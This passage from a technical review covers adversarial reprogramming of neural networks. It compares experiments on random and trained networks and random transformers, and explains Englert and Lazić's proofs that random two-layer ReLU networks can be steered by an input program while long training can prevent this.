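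Some averages combine successful runs with complete failures. With a large digit in a narrow frame (r ≈ 0.46), EfficientNet-B0 averaged 51.5 per cent on MNIST with a standard deviation of 45.1. Three runs near 86 per cent and two near zero would give roughly these figures. Englert and Lazić confirm that standard deviations are large when some runs find a useful program and others do not, but they do not establish why some runs fail. Accuracy can fall below the 10 per cent expected from guessing because the network has a thousand labels, and any label outside the chosen ten counts as an error. At v ≈ 0.046, the MNIST results varied much less. The standard deviation was 3 points or less for every network except ResNet V2 152, where it was 10.

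### How much the fix explains

The new experiments changed both the blending scheme and the normalisation, so the headline figures cannot show how much each change contributed. The framing results allow a fairer comparison. The next table gives MNIST accuracy in per cent for the four architectures in both studies. In the framed versions, the digit is about a tenth as wide as the image.

| Architecture | Random, framed (Elsayed and colleagues) | Random, framed, with fix (Englert and Lazić) | Random, blended, with fix (Englert and Lazić) | Trained, framed (Elsayed and colleagues) |
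|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 45.4 | 77.3 | 90.2 | 97.5 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 93.3 | 77.1 | 88.8 | 95.0 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 17.6 | 78.3 | 90.9 | 96.6 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 10.3 | 33.6 | 72.0 | 95.3 |

For three of the four networks, accuracy was much higher with the fix, even though the digit still sat in a frame. Blending added another 12 to 38 points. Accuracy on ResNet V2 50 fell from 93.3 to 77.1 per cent, which the diagnosis does not predict. The earlier figure may be higher because Elsayed and colleagues fitted their program for about 200 passes through the training images instead of 20. The successes are also more convincing because they needed only 20 passes, whereas the earlier failures had all had at least 80.

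The results differ most strikingly for EfficientNet. Zheng and colleagues got 11.8 per cent accuracy on MNIST from an untrained EfficientNet, with framed digits an eighth as wide as the image. Englert and Lazić, who also used a frame, got 88.5 per cent with slightly smaller digits and 88.9 per cent with slightly larger ones. Zheng's group made the task easier in one respect, by choosing among only ten labels, but fitted the program on 5,000 digits instead of 60,000.

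All these comparisons are between separate studies. Englert and Lazić did not run their own procedure with the normalisation layers left at 0 and 1, which would have isolated the effect of the fix. They also did not retest Inception V4 and Inception-ResNet V2, two of the networks on which reprogramming originally failed.

The diagnosis also cannot explain every failure. AlexNet dates from 2012, before batch normalisation was invented, and Zheng and colleagues describe normalising only its input. LSTMs do not normally contain batch-normalisation layers either. These networks may have had other scaling problems, or they may really have needed training.

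Training still appears to help on MNIST. With blending and the fix, the random Inception V3 made about four times as many errors as the trained one did with a frame. Some of the remaining gap may come from the shorter fitting, because Englert and Lazić did not reprogram trained networks under the same conditions. They conclude only that training may matter less than people had thought.

MNIST is also too easy to show much about what random networks can do. At v ≈ 0.046, most of the random networks only matched a stand-alone linear classifier, at about 90 per cent accuracy. EfficientNet-B0 was the only one that did clearly better, reaching 95 per cent at its best value of v. Matching a linear classifier is still an achievement, because a program cannot directly set the weights of one, and the result agrees with the theorem that Englert and Lazić proved for random two-layer networks. But they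 did not test any task as hard as CIFAR-10, which was difficult even for trained networks, and they list harder tasks as future work.

### Random transformers

Later studies tested transformers, the kind of network used in language models. Transformers usually use layer normalisation, which calculates a new mean and variance for each input, so it works without training and avoids the fault described above.

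In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the middle of a two-layer transformer at its random starting weights. They trained only the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token and position in the input) and the output layer, which turns the result into a choice of token. The table gives median test accuracy in per cent over ten random networks.

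| Task | Embeddings only | Output layer only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the value paired with a marker | 100.0 | 17.7 | 100.0 |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100.0 | 27.3 | 100.0 |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 100.0 | 92.3 | 100.0 |
| Adding two numbers modulo 199 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 100.0 |

The first column is the closest to adversarial reprogramming, because the output side stays fixed. On three tasks, changing how the input enters the random network was enough to solve the task. On the fourth, accuracy was 68.3 per cent on the training examples but 1.2 per cent on new ones, so the embeddings had memorised answers without capturing the rule. The method is also more flexible than an adversarial program, because it learns a separate vector for every token and position, while a program adds the same pattern to every input.

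These networks represented each token with 1,024 numbers, and their performance depended heavily on that size. When a random transformer used only 16 numbers per token and had its input and output layers trained, its accuracy on modular addition was 1.3 per cent, while a fully trained transformer of the same size reached 97.2 per cent.

Random networks were also poor at storing arbitrary facts. Zhong and Andreas trained transformers to memorise a random table that assigns a number to each pair of numbers. A fully trained network got 80.5 per cent of the entries right and a random one got 4.5 per cent. The random network had fewer trainable parameters, but it also stored less in each, 0.41 bits compared with 2.88. So a random transformer can carry out a general procedure much more easily than it can memorise a long list of unrelated answers.

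Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that a soft prompt can make a random transformer with a single attention layer approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions. The soft prompt is a series of n learned vectors placed before the input x. The attention layer outputs a weighted average of values computed from these vectors and x, with each weight proportional to the exponential of a score.

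The proof starts from n training examples x₁, …, xₙ with answers y₁, …, yₙ. Hsu and Lai choose the i-th prompt vector so that its value is yᵢ and its score is

x·xᵢ/h² − ‖xᵢ‖²/(2h²) + β,

where h and β are constants. Apart from terms that are the same for every i, this equals −‖x − xᵢ‖²/(2h²). Those shared terms cancel in the average, so the examples closest to x get the most weight. A large β makes the contribution of x itself negligible. The output is then close to an average of the known answers for nearby examples, which is a standard statistical method called kernel regression.

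Finding each prompt vector means solving d + 2 linear equations, where d is the input dimension. If the transformer's vectors have at least d + 2 entries, random weights make the equations solvable with probability 1. The error shrinks towards zero as n grows. Small experiments on artificial data agreed with the main steps of the construction.

This result is stronger than any from the image experiments, but it uses a more powerful kind of input. The prompt contains the training examples and their answers, so the frozen network only has to compare a new input with them. The prompt can be as long as the task requires, whereas an adversarial program has the fixed size of an image.

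In other experiments, trained weights worked better than random ones. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), a frozen six-layer transformer with random weights did worse at copying and addition than six frozen layers from Gemma 4 31B, a trained language model. The gap was larger on Rule 90, a task in which each cell in a row becomes 1 if its two neighbours differ and 0 if they match. The random transformer's training loss on this task stayed at about 0.693, the loss from guessing between two equally likely answers, for 50,000 steps.

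## The proof that a random two-layer ReLU network can be reprogrammed

The experiments on random networks show that reprogramming often works on untrained networks, but not why. Englert and Lazić explained this for one simple kind of network and task at NeurIPS 2022, a machine-learning conference. They proved that a suitable program brings the expected accuracy of a random two-layer ReLU network arbitrarily close to 100 per cent, if the network is large enough and has no more units than input coordinates. About half of the units happen to push the output in the right direction for the new task, and the program switches the other half off.

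### The network and the task

The network takes an input x with d coordinates, passes it through k units and outputs

N(x) = a₁ max(0, w₁·x) + a₂ max(0, w₂·x) + … + a_k max(0, w_k·x).

A positive output means label +1 and a negative output means label −1. Every entry of every weight vector w_j is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Each output weight a_j is 1/√k or −1/√k with equal probability. The units have no biases, and k is at most d. These scales keep the signals moderate. For an input of length √d, each w_j·x has variance 1, and the output of a wide network has variance about 1/2.

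Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, introduced the task that Englert and Lazić use, the Bernoulli data model. It has three parameters. The direction φ is a vector whose d entries are all 1/√d or −1/√d, so its length is 1. The radius ρ sets the length of the inputs, and the class bias τ, between 0 and 1/2, sets how easy the task is. An example arises in three steps:

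1. Choose the label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Start from the point yρφ. The two classes therefore start from opposite corners of a hypercube.
3. Flip the sign of each coordinate independently with probability 1/2 − τ.

At τ = 1/2 no coordinate flips, so the task has only two inputs. At τ = 0.1 each coordinate keeps its sign with probability 0.6. As τ approaches 0, the inputs approach pure noise.

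Schmidt and colleagues based the Bernoulli model on MNIST, in which most pixels are almost fully black or white. The two have little else in common. MNIST has ten classes, no digit is the negative of another, and neighbouring pixels tend to change together because they belong to the same stroke. In the model, every coordinate flips independently and is equally informative, so the best possible classifier is a majority vote. It checks whether more coordinates of x agree or disagree in sign with φ, which is the same as taking the sign of φ·x.

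### Building the program

Adding a program p to the input gives unit j a bias of w_j·p, so reprogramming the network means choosing good biases and then finding a p that produces them.

Englert and Lazić sort the units by the sign of a_j(w_j·φ). A unit is helpful if this product is positive and unhelpful otherwise. A helpful unit with w_j·φ > 0 tends to fire on inputs from class +1 and raises the output when it does. A helpful unit with w_j·φ < 0 tends to fire on class −1 and lowers the output. Both move the output towards the correct label, while unhelpful units move it away. Since a_j is equally likely to be positive or negative, each unit is helpful with probability 1/2. Without a program, the effects of the two groups cancel on average, and the network does no better than guessing.

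If m units are unhelpful, the biases to aim for are

p′_j = 0 for each helpful unit, and p′_j = −√(d/m) for each unhelpful unit.

The negative bias keeps an unhelpful unit below zero on almost every input, so its ReLU outputs zero. The reprogrammer finds the program p by solving Wp = p′, where the rows of W are the weight vectors. The condition k ≤ d guarantees a solution, because up to d random Gaussian vectors are linearly independent with probability 1.

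The m non-zero entries of p′ each have square d/m, so p′ has length √d. Multiplying the shortest solution by W changes its length by a factor that, for large d, is roughly between 1 − √(k/d) and 1 + √(k/d). The result is p′, so the program's length is √d divided by this factor. If d is 100 times k, the program's length is between about 0.91√d and 1.11√d, and a typical coordinate is about 1 in size. When k is close to d, the lower bound on the factor is close to zero, and the program may have to be much longer.

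### A four-unit example

Let d = k = 4, ρ = 1 and φ = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2. We choose simple weights, rather than random ones, so that each unit depends on a single coordinate. The output weights are ±1/2.

| Unit | Weight vector | Computes | Output weight | a_j(w_j·φ) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | max(0, x₁) | +1/2 | +1/4 | Helpful |
| 2 | (0, −1, 0, 0) | max(0, −x₂) | −1/2 | +1/4 | Helpful |
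| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | max(0, x₃) | −1/2 | −1/4 | Unhelpful |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, −1) | max(0, −x₄) | +1/2 | −1/4 | Unhelpful |

On the corner φ, units 1 and 3 fire and contribute +0.25 and −0.25, so the bare network outputs 0. On −φ, units 2 and 4 fire and also cancel, so the output is again 0 and does not distinguish the two classes.

Two units are unhelpful, so each needs a bias of −√(4/2) = −√2. Unit 3 takes x₃ as input, so p₃ = −√2. Unit 4 takes −x₄ as input, so p₄ = √2. The program is p = (0, 0, −√2, √2), with length 2 = √d. With this program, units 3 and 4 output zero on both corners, and the network outputs +0.25 on φ and −0.25 on −φ.

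The program (−√2, √2, 0, 0) turns off units 1 and 2 instead. The same network then outputs −0.25 on φ and +0.25 on −φ, so the reprogrammer can get either assignment of labels without changing the weights.

But four units are too few to tolerate noise. Flipping the first coordinate of φ gives x = (−1, 1, 1, 1)/2. Three of the four coordinates still indicate class +1, but unit 1 no longer fires. With the original program the output is 0, a tie, which counts as an error. The network is right only when both x₁ and x₂ keep their signs, which happens with probability (1/2 + τ)². At τ = 0.4 that is 81 per cent, worse than the 90 per cent from reading one coordinate alone. In a wider network, many other helpful units would still push the output toward the correct label.

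### How the proof works

An input x from class +1 makes an angle α with φ, so φ·x = ρ cos α. The argument for class −1 is the same with the signs reversed. The proof treats the two groups of units separately.

Lemma 6 covers the helpful units. A helpful unit that fires adds (w_j·x)/√k to the output if w_j·φ is positive and subtracts it if w_j·φ is negative. Englert and Lazić combine these cases by reversing every weight vector for which w_j·φ is negative, so that the resulting vector v_j always has a positive v_j·φ. Every helpful unit that fires then contributes (v_j·x)/√k. Given v_j, the unit is helpful with probability 1/2 and, independently, fires with probability 1/2, so about a quarter of all k units contribute.

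Each contribution has two parts, because x has a component along φ and a component perpendicular to it. The component along φ contributes ρ cos α (v_j·φ)/√k, which is positive for every unit whenever cos α is positive. The perpendicular component contributes noise that is as likely to be negative as positive. As the network gets wider, the sum of the first parts grows like √k, while the typical size of the summed noise stays the same. With enough units, the total is close to a positive multiple of φ·x, the quantity that the best classifier uses.

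Lemma 7 limits the damage from the unhelpful units. Such a unit fires only if w_j·x is greater than √(d/m). Since w_j·x has a standard deviation of ρ/√d and m is at most k, this threshold is at least d/(√k ρ) standard deviations above the mean. For d = 100,000, k = 1,000 and inputs of length √d, that is 10 standard deviations, so an unhelpful unit almost never fires.

It remains to check that the inputs point in the right direction. Each coordinate agrees with the class corner with probability 1/2 + τ and disagrees with probability 1/2 − τ, so y cos α averages 2τ. In high dimensions it rarely falls far below this. Theorem 8 combines the three steps. With probability at least (1 − C₁γ)(1 − δ) over the random network and the random example,

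y·N(p + x) > (√k ρ/√d) × [C₂τ − C₃ exp(−d²/(2kρ²)) min(1, kρ²/d²) − C₄√(ln(1/γ)/k) − C₅√(ln(1/δ)/d)],

provided that 2dτ² ≥ ln(1/δ). If the right-hand side is positive, the network gives the correct label. The term C₂τ is the signal from the helpful units, and the next term is the average interference from the unhelpful ones. The last two allow for chance variation in the weights and in the input. The constants are roughly C₁ = 2.40, C₂ = 0.157, C₃ = 0.399, C₄ = 4.79 and C₅ = 0.111. The reprogrammer does not choose γ and δ. They are small probabilities of failure, and making them smaller raises the promised accuracy but also makes the bracket smaller.

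### How width limits the task

Corollary 1 gives conditions under which the signal wins as d grows. Suppose that k grows like d^η_k, that ρ grows no faster than d^η_ρ, and that 1/τ tends to infinity but grows no faster than d^η_τ, with all three exponents between 0 and 1. If

η_ρ < 1 − η_k/2 and η_τ < η_k/2,

then the expected accuracy is arbitrarily close to 100 per cent for large enough d. The first condition makes √k ρ small compared with d, which keeps the unhelpful units silent. The second makes 1/τ small compared with √k, so that the signal exceeds the noise. A wider network can therefore handle noisier tasks, but only with shorter inputs:

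| Width k grows like | ρ must grow more slowly than | 1/τ must grow more slowly than |
|---|---|---|
| d^0.2 | d^0.9 | d^0.1 |
| d^0.5 | d^0.75 | d^0.25 |
| d | d^0.5 | d^0.5 |

The limit on ρ matters less than it seems. Doubling both p and x doubles this network's output without changing its sign, so only their relative size matters. A reprogrammer with larger inputs could therefore use a larger program to produce more negative biases. The limit on τ is more fundamental, because a larger program does not reduce the noise in the helpful units.

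Englert and Lazić see a parallel between the theorem and their experiments, in which accuracy was best at intermediate values of v, the weight of the image in the blend. The theorem may explain only the decline at high v, since a stronger input can activate the unhelpful units. A weaker input never reduces the accuracy that Theorem 8 guarantees, yet accuracy on MNIST fell to between 10 and 13 per cent when v was about 0.001. This is possibly because the constructed program gives helpful units a bias of exactly zero, so even a faint input determines whether they fire. A program found by gradient descent doesn't set these biases exactly to zero, and what remains of them could outweigh a faint image.

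The theorem also has a version for the Gaussian data model, another task from Schmidt and colleagues. The two classes are round clouds centred on ϱφ and −ϱφ, where φ can be any vector of length 1, and each coordinate has Gaussian noise with standard deviation ς. The noise has length about √d ς, so the task is hard when √d ς/ϱ is large. Lemmas 6 and 7 apply unchanged, because they depend only on the length of x and its angle with φ. The main condition is that √d ς/ϱ grows more slowly than √k, so again wider networks can handle harder tasks. The theorem also limits ϱ and ς separately, to keep the unhelpful units inactive.

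### How large the network has to be

"Sufficiently large" could mean a hundred units or a billion. The figures below are rough calculations from the construction and its constants, not results from the paper. A simulation would be a useful check.

With γ = 0.01, Theorem 8 can promise an accuracy of at most 97.6 per cent. It promises nothing unless C₂τ is greater than C₄√(ln(1/γ)/k), which means

k > (C₄/(C₂τ))² ln(1/γ).

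At τ = 1/2, the easiest possible setting, k has to exceed about 17,000. At τ = 0.1 it has to exceed about 430,000. The input needs at least k coordinates, and an image for Inception V3 has 268,203, too few for τ = 0.1.

Networks far smaller than this should work. At τ = 1/2, every input is exactly ρφ or −ρφ, with no component perpendicular to φ, so every helpful unit that fires pushes the output toward the correct label. If the unhelpful units do not fire, the network fails only when no helpful unit fires. This happens with probability (3/4)^k, which drops below 1 per cent at k = 17.

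For noisier tasks, the argument behind Lemma 6 gives a direct estimate. On average, the helpful units together contribute about 0.2√k cos α, in units of ρ/√d, and the standard deviation of their sum is about 0.5 in the same units. Since cos α is about 2τ, the ratio of signal to noise is roughly

0.4√k × 2τ = 0.8τ√k.

At τ = 0.1 and k = 1,000, this ratio is about 2.5, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 99 per cent if d is well above k. With k = 100, the estimated accuracy is 79 per cent.

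Most of the gap comes from cautious steps in the proof. Englert and Lazić count only about 40 per cent of the average signal from the helpful units. More than half of C₄ (2.93 out of 4.79) allows for chance variation in the unhelpful units, and they bound this variation as if the program had not silenced those units. This caution does not matter for a result about very large d, but it makes the theorem a poor guide to the width a real network would need.

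### What the theorem establishes

The theorem concerns the average accuracy over random networks, so some individual networks may do badly, though only a few can if the average is high. For example, if the expected accuracy is 99 per cent, at most a tenth of networks can have an accuracy of 90 per cent or less. The theorem also fixes the task before drawing the network, so it does not show that a single network can be reprogrammed for all 2^d possible directions φ, each with its own program.

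A more important limit is that constructing p requires knowing every first-layer weight, the sign of every output weight, and φ itself. Anyone who knows φ can classify x by the sign of φ·x without the network. This direct method is also more accurate, since its signal-to-noise ratio is about 2τ√d for small τ, compared with 0.8τ√k for the network, and d is at least as large as k. By this estimate, 1,000 random units are about as reliable as a majority vote among 160 coordinates.

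Even someone who does not know φ may not need the network. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a single labelled example (x, y) is enough to build a linear classifier with at most 1 per cent error, provided τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4). The classifier uses y·x as its weights. Two examples from the same class have an average cosine of 4τ², while chance variation in the cosine is about 1/√d. At τ = 0.1 and d = 100,000, the average is more than 12 times the chance variation.

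The theorem is therefore evidence that random networks are steerable, but not that they contain knowledge about the task, because all of that knowledge comes from the program. Steerability is still a meaningful property, because linear models lack it and Englert and Lazić prove in the same paper that some trained networks do too. The theorem about random networks also bears on a popular explanation of adversarial examples, that training makes networks sensitive to patterns that are useful for prediction but easy to disturb. A random network has learned no such patterns, so Englert and Lazić conclude that this sensitivity cannot fully explain why reprogramming works.

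### Adversarial examples in random networks

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) had already studied adversarial examples on random networks with the same distribution of weights. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, they prove that for an input of length √d, one gradient step of roughly constant length usually flips the sign of the output. The step is only about 1/√d of the input's length, or 1 per cent for d = 10,000.

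The proof uses the network's behaviour near a given input. The output is typically about 1 in size, and so is the length of its gradient. The gradient hardly changes within any distance much smaller than √d, so the network is almost linear there, with a slope of about 1. A step of length about 1 is therefore enough to push the output past zero.

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. Their theorem requires each layer to be much narrower than the one before, a condition similar to k ≤ d. Bubeck and colleagues then covered two-layer ReLU networks with widths from somewhat above d up to a limit that grows almost exponentially with a power of d. Montanari and Wu (2022) removed the upper limit on width in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*.

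In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extend the result to networks with any fixed number of layers. They also show that depth can remove the effect, because some very deep random networks compute an almost constant function. Such a network would also be hard to reprogram. This may be relevant to the poor results for the 152-layer ResNet, although that network has normalisation layers and shortcuts between layers, which the theorem does not cover.

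More recent proofs cover convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) proves that small adversarial changes exist for random convolutional ReLU networks of any width, but gives no method for finding them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that one gradient step finds adversarial changes that are almost as small as possible. This second proof doesn't apply to ReLU networks, because it needs a smooth activation function, and it limits how much the width can increase from layer to layer.

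None of these theorems implies that reprogramming is possible, since the near-linearity behind several of them is an obstacle to it. Bubeck and colleagues note that, in the ReLU case, a step along the sum of all a_j w_j, which is the same direction for every input, also works. But a step in that direction raises every output, and a step in the opposite direction lowers every output, so neither can sort the inputs into two classes.

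A program avoids this limit because of its length. When x has length √d, the values w_j·x are typically about 1 in size, and a much shorter perturbation changes most of them too little to switch a unit on or off. The program that Englert and Lazić construct has length about √d, which is enough to switch off half the network. Because k ≤ d, the reprogrammer can choose every bias and so produce any of the 2^k combinations of active and inactive units. Englert and Lazić therefore describe a program as a point in input space near which the boundary between the labels has roughly the shape the new task needs.

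### Wider networks, deeper networks and gradient descent

Englert and Lazić list three extensions for future work: networks wider than their input, networks with more layers, and programs found by gradient methods. No proof of any of these for their setting seems to have appeared by late 2026. Chung and colleagues cite Englert and Lazić's paper but describe their own kernel analysis as, to their knowledge, the first formal theory of model reprogramming. They analyse a different problem, in which the models are very wide and the output mapping is trainable. Ye and colleagues also cite the theorem, but they study what limits a reprogrammed model and how many examples it needs.

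The condition k ≤ d probably reflects the method of proof more than a real limit. When k is greater than d, the equations Wp = p′ usually have no exact solution, but an approximate one might be enough, because the program only has to make enough unhelpful units sufficiently negative while leaving enough helpful ones active. It is less clear how far this can go, since the program has only d adjustable numbers however many units it has to control. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams, Ryoo and colleagues, 2024) shows that random networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region when every bias can be set freely, but a program can't set them all freely once k exceeds d.

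Deeper networks raise a different difficulty. In the two-layer network, each unit's bias depends linearly on p, but in a deeper network the program reaches later units only through earlier ReLUs. Choosing their biases therefore means solving nonlinear equations, and the shift a later unit receives can vary with x. Gradient descent is also not given φ or the set of helpful units, and has to find both from labelled examples. It did something comparable in the experiments on random image networks, which are far deeper than the network in the theorem, but there is still no proof that it succeeds even with two layers.

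## The proof that training can make reprogramming fail

Englert and Lazić also proved that training can make reprogramming fail. In the limit of infinite training on a special kind of data set, a two-layer ReLU network responds to only two directions in its input. For many new tasks, no program then does better than guessing unless the reprogrammer also changes the output mapping.

A network with many units can usually fit its training data in infinitely many ways, but gradient descent tends towards solutions of a particular kind. The proof relies on this tendency, which is called implicit bias.

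### The training data and the starting weights

A data set with labels +1 and −1 is orthogonally separable if any two examples x and x′ satisfy

x·x′ > 0 when their labels match, and x·x′ ≤ 0 when their labels differ.

Two examples of the same class therefore form an acute angle, and two of opposite classes form a right or obtuse angle. The simplest case has one example per class, such as (1, 0) with label +1 and (0, 1) with label −1.

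This condition is strict. In the Bernoulli data model with d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, the cosine between two samples of the same class averages 0.64 at τ = 0.4 and varies by only about 0.03, so practically every sample meets the condition. At τ = 0.1, the cosine averages 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.036, and roughly one same-class pair in eight violates the condition by forming an obtuse angle. Ordinary images also violate it if black pixels count as 0 and lighter ones as positive numbers, unless images from different classes never have non-black pixels in the same position.

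The training method is gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The weights θ move continuously according to

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

The loss L is the sum of either e^(−u) or ln(1 + e^(−u)) over the training examples, where u = y·N(x) is positive when the network classifies x correctly. Neither function reaches zero, so larger weights can always lower the loss further.

The starting weights have to meet two conditions:

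- **Balanced:** each unit's output weight a_j has the same size as the length of its weight vector w_j, and neither is zero.
- **Live:** for each class, at least one unit whose output weight has that class's sign fires on at least one example of the class.

The network can have any width, so the condition k ≤ d from the theorem on random networks does not apply here.

### How training leaves only two directions

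Gradient flow changes a_j² and ‖w_j‖² at the same rate, so the units stay balanced. It also never brings an output weight to zero, so output weights that start positive stay positive.

For such a positive unit, training adds multiples of the positive examples that activate it to its weight vector w_j and subtracts multiples of the negative examples that activate it. Because of the angles between the examples, none of these changes lowers w_j·x for a positive example or raises it for a negative one. The proof needs orthogonal separability to guarantee this.

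Englert and Lazić use this to show that for every training example, w_j·x grows without limit for at least one unit. This implies their Theorem 2, that at some point the total loss falls below the loss of a single example with output 0. A misclassified example would contribute at least that much, so from then on the network classifies all the training data correctly.

Earlier theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky show that the loss then tends to zero, the weights grow without limit, and their direction converges. The limiting direction satisfies the standard optimality conditions for a maximum-margin problem, which is to find the shortest weight vector that gives y·N(x) ≥ 1 on every example.

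For orthogonally separable data, these conditions leave few possibilities. Let v₊ be the shortest vector with v₊·x ≥ 1 for every positive training example, and v₋ the shortest vector with v₋·x ≥ 1 for every negative one. Corollary 3 states that, relative to the total size of the weights, every unit turns towards v₊, turns towards v₋ or shrinks to nothing. The units in each group then add up to a single ReLU, and the limiting network has the same sign as

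max(0, v₊·x) − max(0, v₋·x).

With the training examples (1, 0) and (0, 1), this is max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂), whether the network started with two units or ten thousand.

Phuong and Lampert (2021) proved an earlier version under stronger assumptions in *The Inductive Bias of ReLU Networks on Orthogonally Separable Data*. They required starting weights close to zero, which they considered crucial because short weight vectors can change direction quickly. They also required the examples with v₊·x exactly 1 to span the input space, and likewise for v₋, which takes at least d such examples per class. Englert and Lazić removed both requirements and extended the result to the exponential loss. They also determined the relative weight of the two ReLUs, which the earlier theorem had left open.

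Phuong and Lampert also tested their prediction with ordinary training. They trained a network of 100 units on 500 artificial examples, each with 20 coordinates, using stochastic gradient descent for 500 passes through the data. The weight vectors ended up almost entirely in a two-dimensional plane, and most had a cosine above 0.9 with their predicted direction. So the collapse can happen without endless training, at least when the starting weights are small, as they were here.

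### Why no program can help

The new task is a Bernoulli data model with direction φ. Suppose that the output mapping keeps the labels as they are and that φ forms an obtuse angle with v₊ − v₋. Proposition 4 limits the accuracy of every program p, and its proof takes four steps:

1. With the program, the output is positive only if v₊·(x + p) is greater than v₋·(x + p), and negative only if it is smaller.
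2. Suppose that v₊·p is at most v₋·p, so the program does not favour class +1. A positive output then requires v₊·x > v₋·x, which means that the input has to satisfy (v₊ − v₋)·x > 0 without help from the program.
3. Inputs from class +1 rarely do so, because they cluster around a multiple of φ, which points the other way. The probability is at most exp(−2dτ² cos²), where cos is the cosine of the angle between v₊ − v₋ and φ.
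4. The network therefore gets almost all of class +1 wrong. If v₊·p is greater than v₋·p, the same argument applies to class −1.

Each class makes up half of the inputs, so even if the network gets the other class entirely right, its accuracy is at most

1/2 + 1/2 · exp(−2dτ² cos²).

The two-coordinate network illustrates the conflict. Suppose the new task has two inputs, (−1, 1) in class +1 and (1, −1) in class −1. A positive output on (−1, 1) requires p₁ − 1 > p₂ + 1, so p₁ has to exceed p₂ by more than 2. A negative output on (1, −1) requires p₂ to exceed p₁ by more than 2, so no program can classify both inputs correctly.

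With d = 784 and τ = 0.1, the exponent is −15.68 cos². At a cosine of −0.5, the bound is 51 per cent, which is practically the same as guessing. At a cosine of −0.1, it is 93 per cent, which rules out very little.

Englert and Lazić prove the same kind of limit for the Gaussian data model, where the exponent is −ϱ² cos²/(2ς²).

### Choosing the output mapping after seeing the task

Englert and Lazić point out that choosing a different output mapping in advance does not solve the problem, because each mapping fails on some tasks. But for any one task, Proposition 4 rules out only one of the two mappings, so a reprogrammer who sees the task first can choose the other. In the two-coordinate example, swapping the labels gives perfect accuracy without any program.

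The calculations that follow are not from their paper. They start from an identity that *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?* (2024) uses for a related purpose, which splits a ReLU into a linear part and an absolute value: max(0, u) = u/2 + |u|/2. Writing s = v₊·x and t = v₋·x, the limiting network computes

(s − t)/2 + (|s| − |t|)/2.

The difference |s| − |t| is never larger in absolute value than s − t, so it can cancel s − t but never reverse its sign. The output is therefore zero when neither ReLU is active, and otherwise has the same sign as (v₊ − v₋)·x. Wherever the output is nonzero, the trained network gives the same result as a linear classifier, and a program can only shift the threshold.

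With the right output mapping, that linear classifier can still be useful. A program can raise v₊·x and v₋·x by the same large amount, which keeps both ReLUs active and makes the network exactly linear. (If v₊ and v₋ point in opposite directions, this is impossible but also unnecessary.) The table shows the consequences for d = 784 and τ = 0.1. The last column assumes that (v₊ − v₋)·x is normally distributed.

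| Size of the cosine | Bound from Proposition 4, wrong mapping (per cent) | Estimated accuracy, right mapping (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | over 99 |
| 0.3 | 62 | 96 |
| 0.2 | 77 | 87 |
| 0.1 | 93 | 72 |
| 0.036 | 99 | 58 |

By the same approximation, a program with the wrong mapping never exceeds 50 per cent, whatever the cosine. The high bounds in the lower rows therefore come from a loose inequality and do not mean that reprogramming would succeed.

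The top and bottom rows correspond to the two kinds of shortfall that Ye and colleagues distinguish. At a cosine of 0.5, the network separates the classes well and only the output mapping can spoil the result. At 0.036, most of the information about the task is lost before the output mapping is applied. Ye and colleagues produced both kinds on an artificial task where the best possible classifier has a 10 per cent error rate. The lowest achievable error rose to 50 per cent when they merged labels that needed different answers, and also when they kept the labels separate but assigned a wrong answer to half of them.

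### Tasks that the trained network barely registers

The last row of the table is the typical case for a task direction chosen at random. In high dimensions, a random φ is nearly perpendicular to v₊ − v₋, and the cosine of the angle between them is about 1/√d in absolute value. The exponent in Proposition 4 is then about −2τ², however large d is, so the bound stays near 99 per cent. Englert and Lazić state that accuracy tends to 1/2 if 1/τ grows more slowly than √d, but this also requires that the cosine does not shrink as d grows. At d = 784, fewer than one direction in 10⁴² has a cosine of 0.5 or more in absolute value. Real task directions are not random, though, and a task that resembles the original could have a much larger cosine.

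Reprogramming still works badly for a random direction, even with the right mapping, because the classes differ too little along v₊ − v₋ compared with the noise. Accuracy at τ = 0.1 is only about 58 per cent. A richer output mapping would hardly help, since even someone who knew φ and could read both v₊·x and v₋·x exactly would average about 60 per cent.

A random network does better because about half of its units help with any direction chosen in advance. By the estimate in the previous section, 100 random units are enough for about 79 per cent accuracy at τ = 0.1. Widening the trained network does not help, because the additional units only repeat the same two directions.

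This advantage depends on being able to switch off a random network's unhelpful units, which an additive program can do but a rotation cannot. Ye and colleagues also tested two untrained networks in their experiment with rotated digits, using the same four rotations and free choice of output mapping as for the trained ones. The untrained networks had error rates of 43.6 and 50.8 per cent, compared with 1 per cent or less for the trained ones.

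### Whether long training is a defence

Englert and Lazić say their result shows that longer training can defend against reprogramming. They left it to others to test this experimentally, and no such test seems to have appeared by late 2026.

One difficulty is that the weights grow slowly. In Phuong and Lampert's analysis, their squared length grows only like the logarithm of the training time, so doubling the length means raising the training time to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 steps to a trillion. Small starting weights soon become negligible, as in their experiment, but large ones could affect the network for any realistic length of training. Englert and Lazić's theorem allows large starting weights only because it describes the limit of infinite training time.

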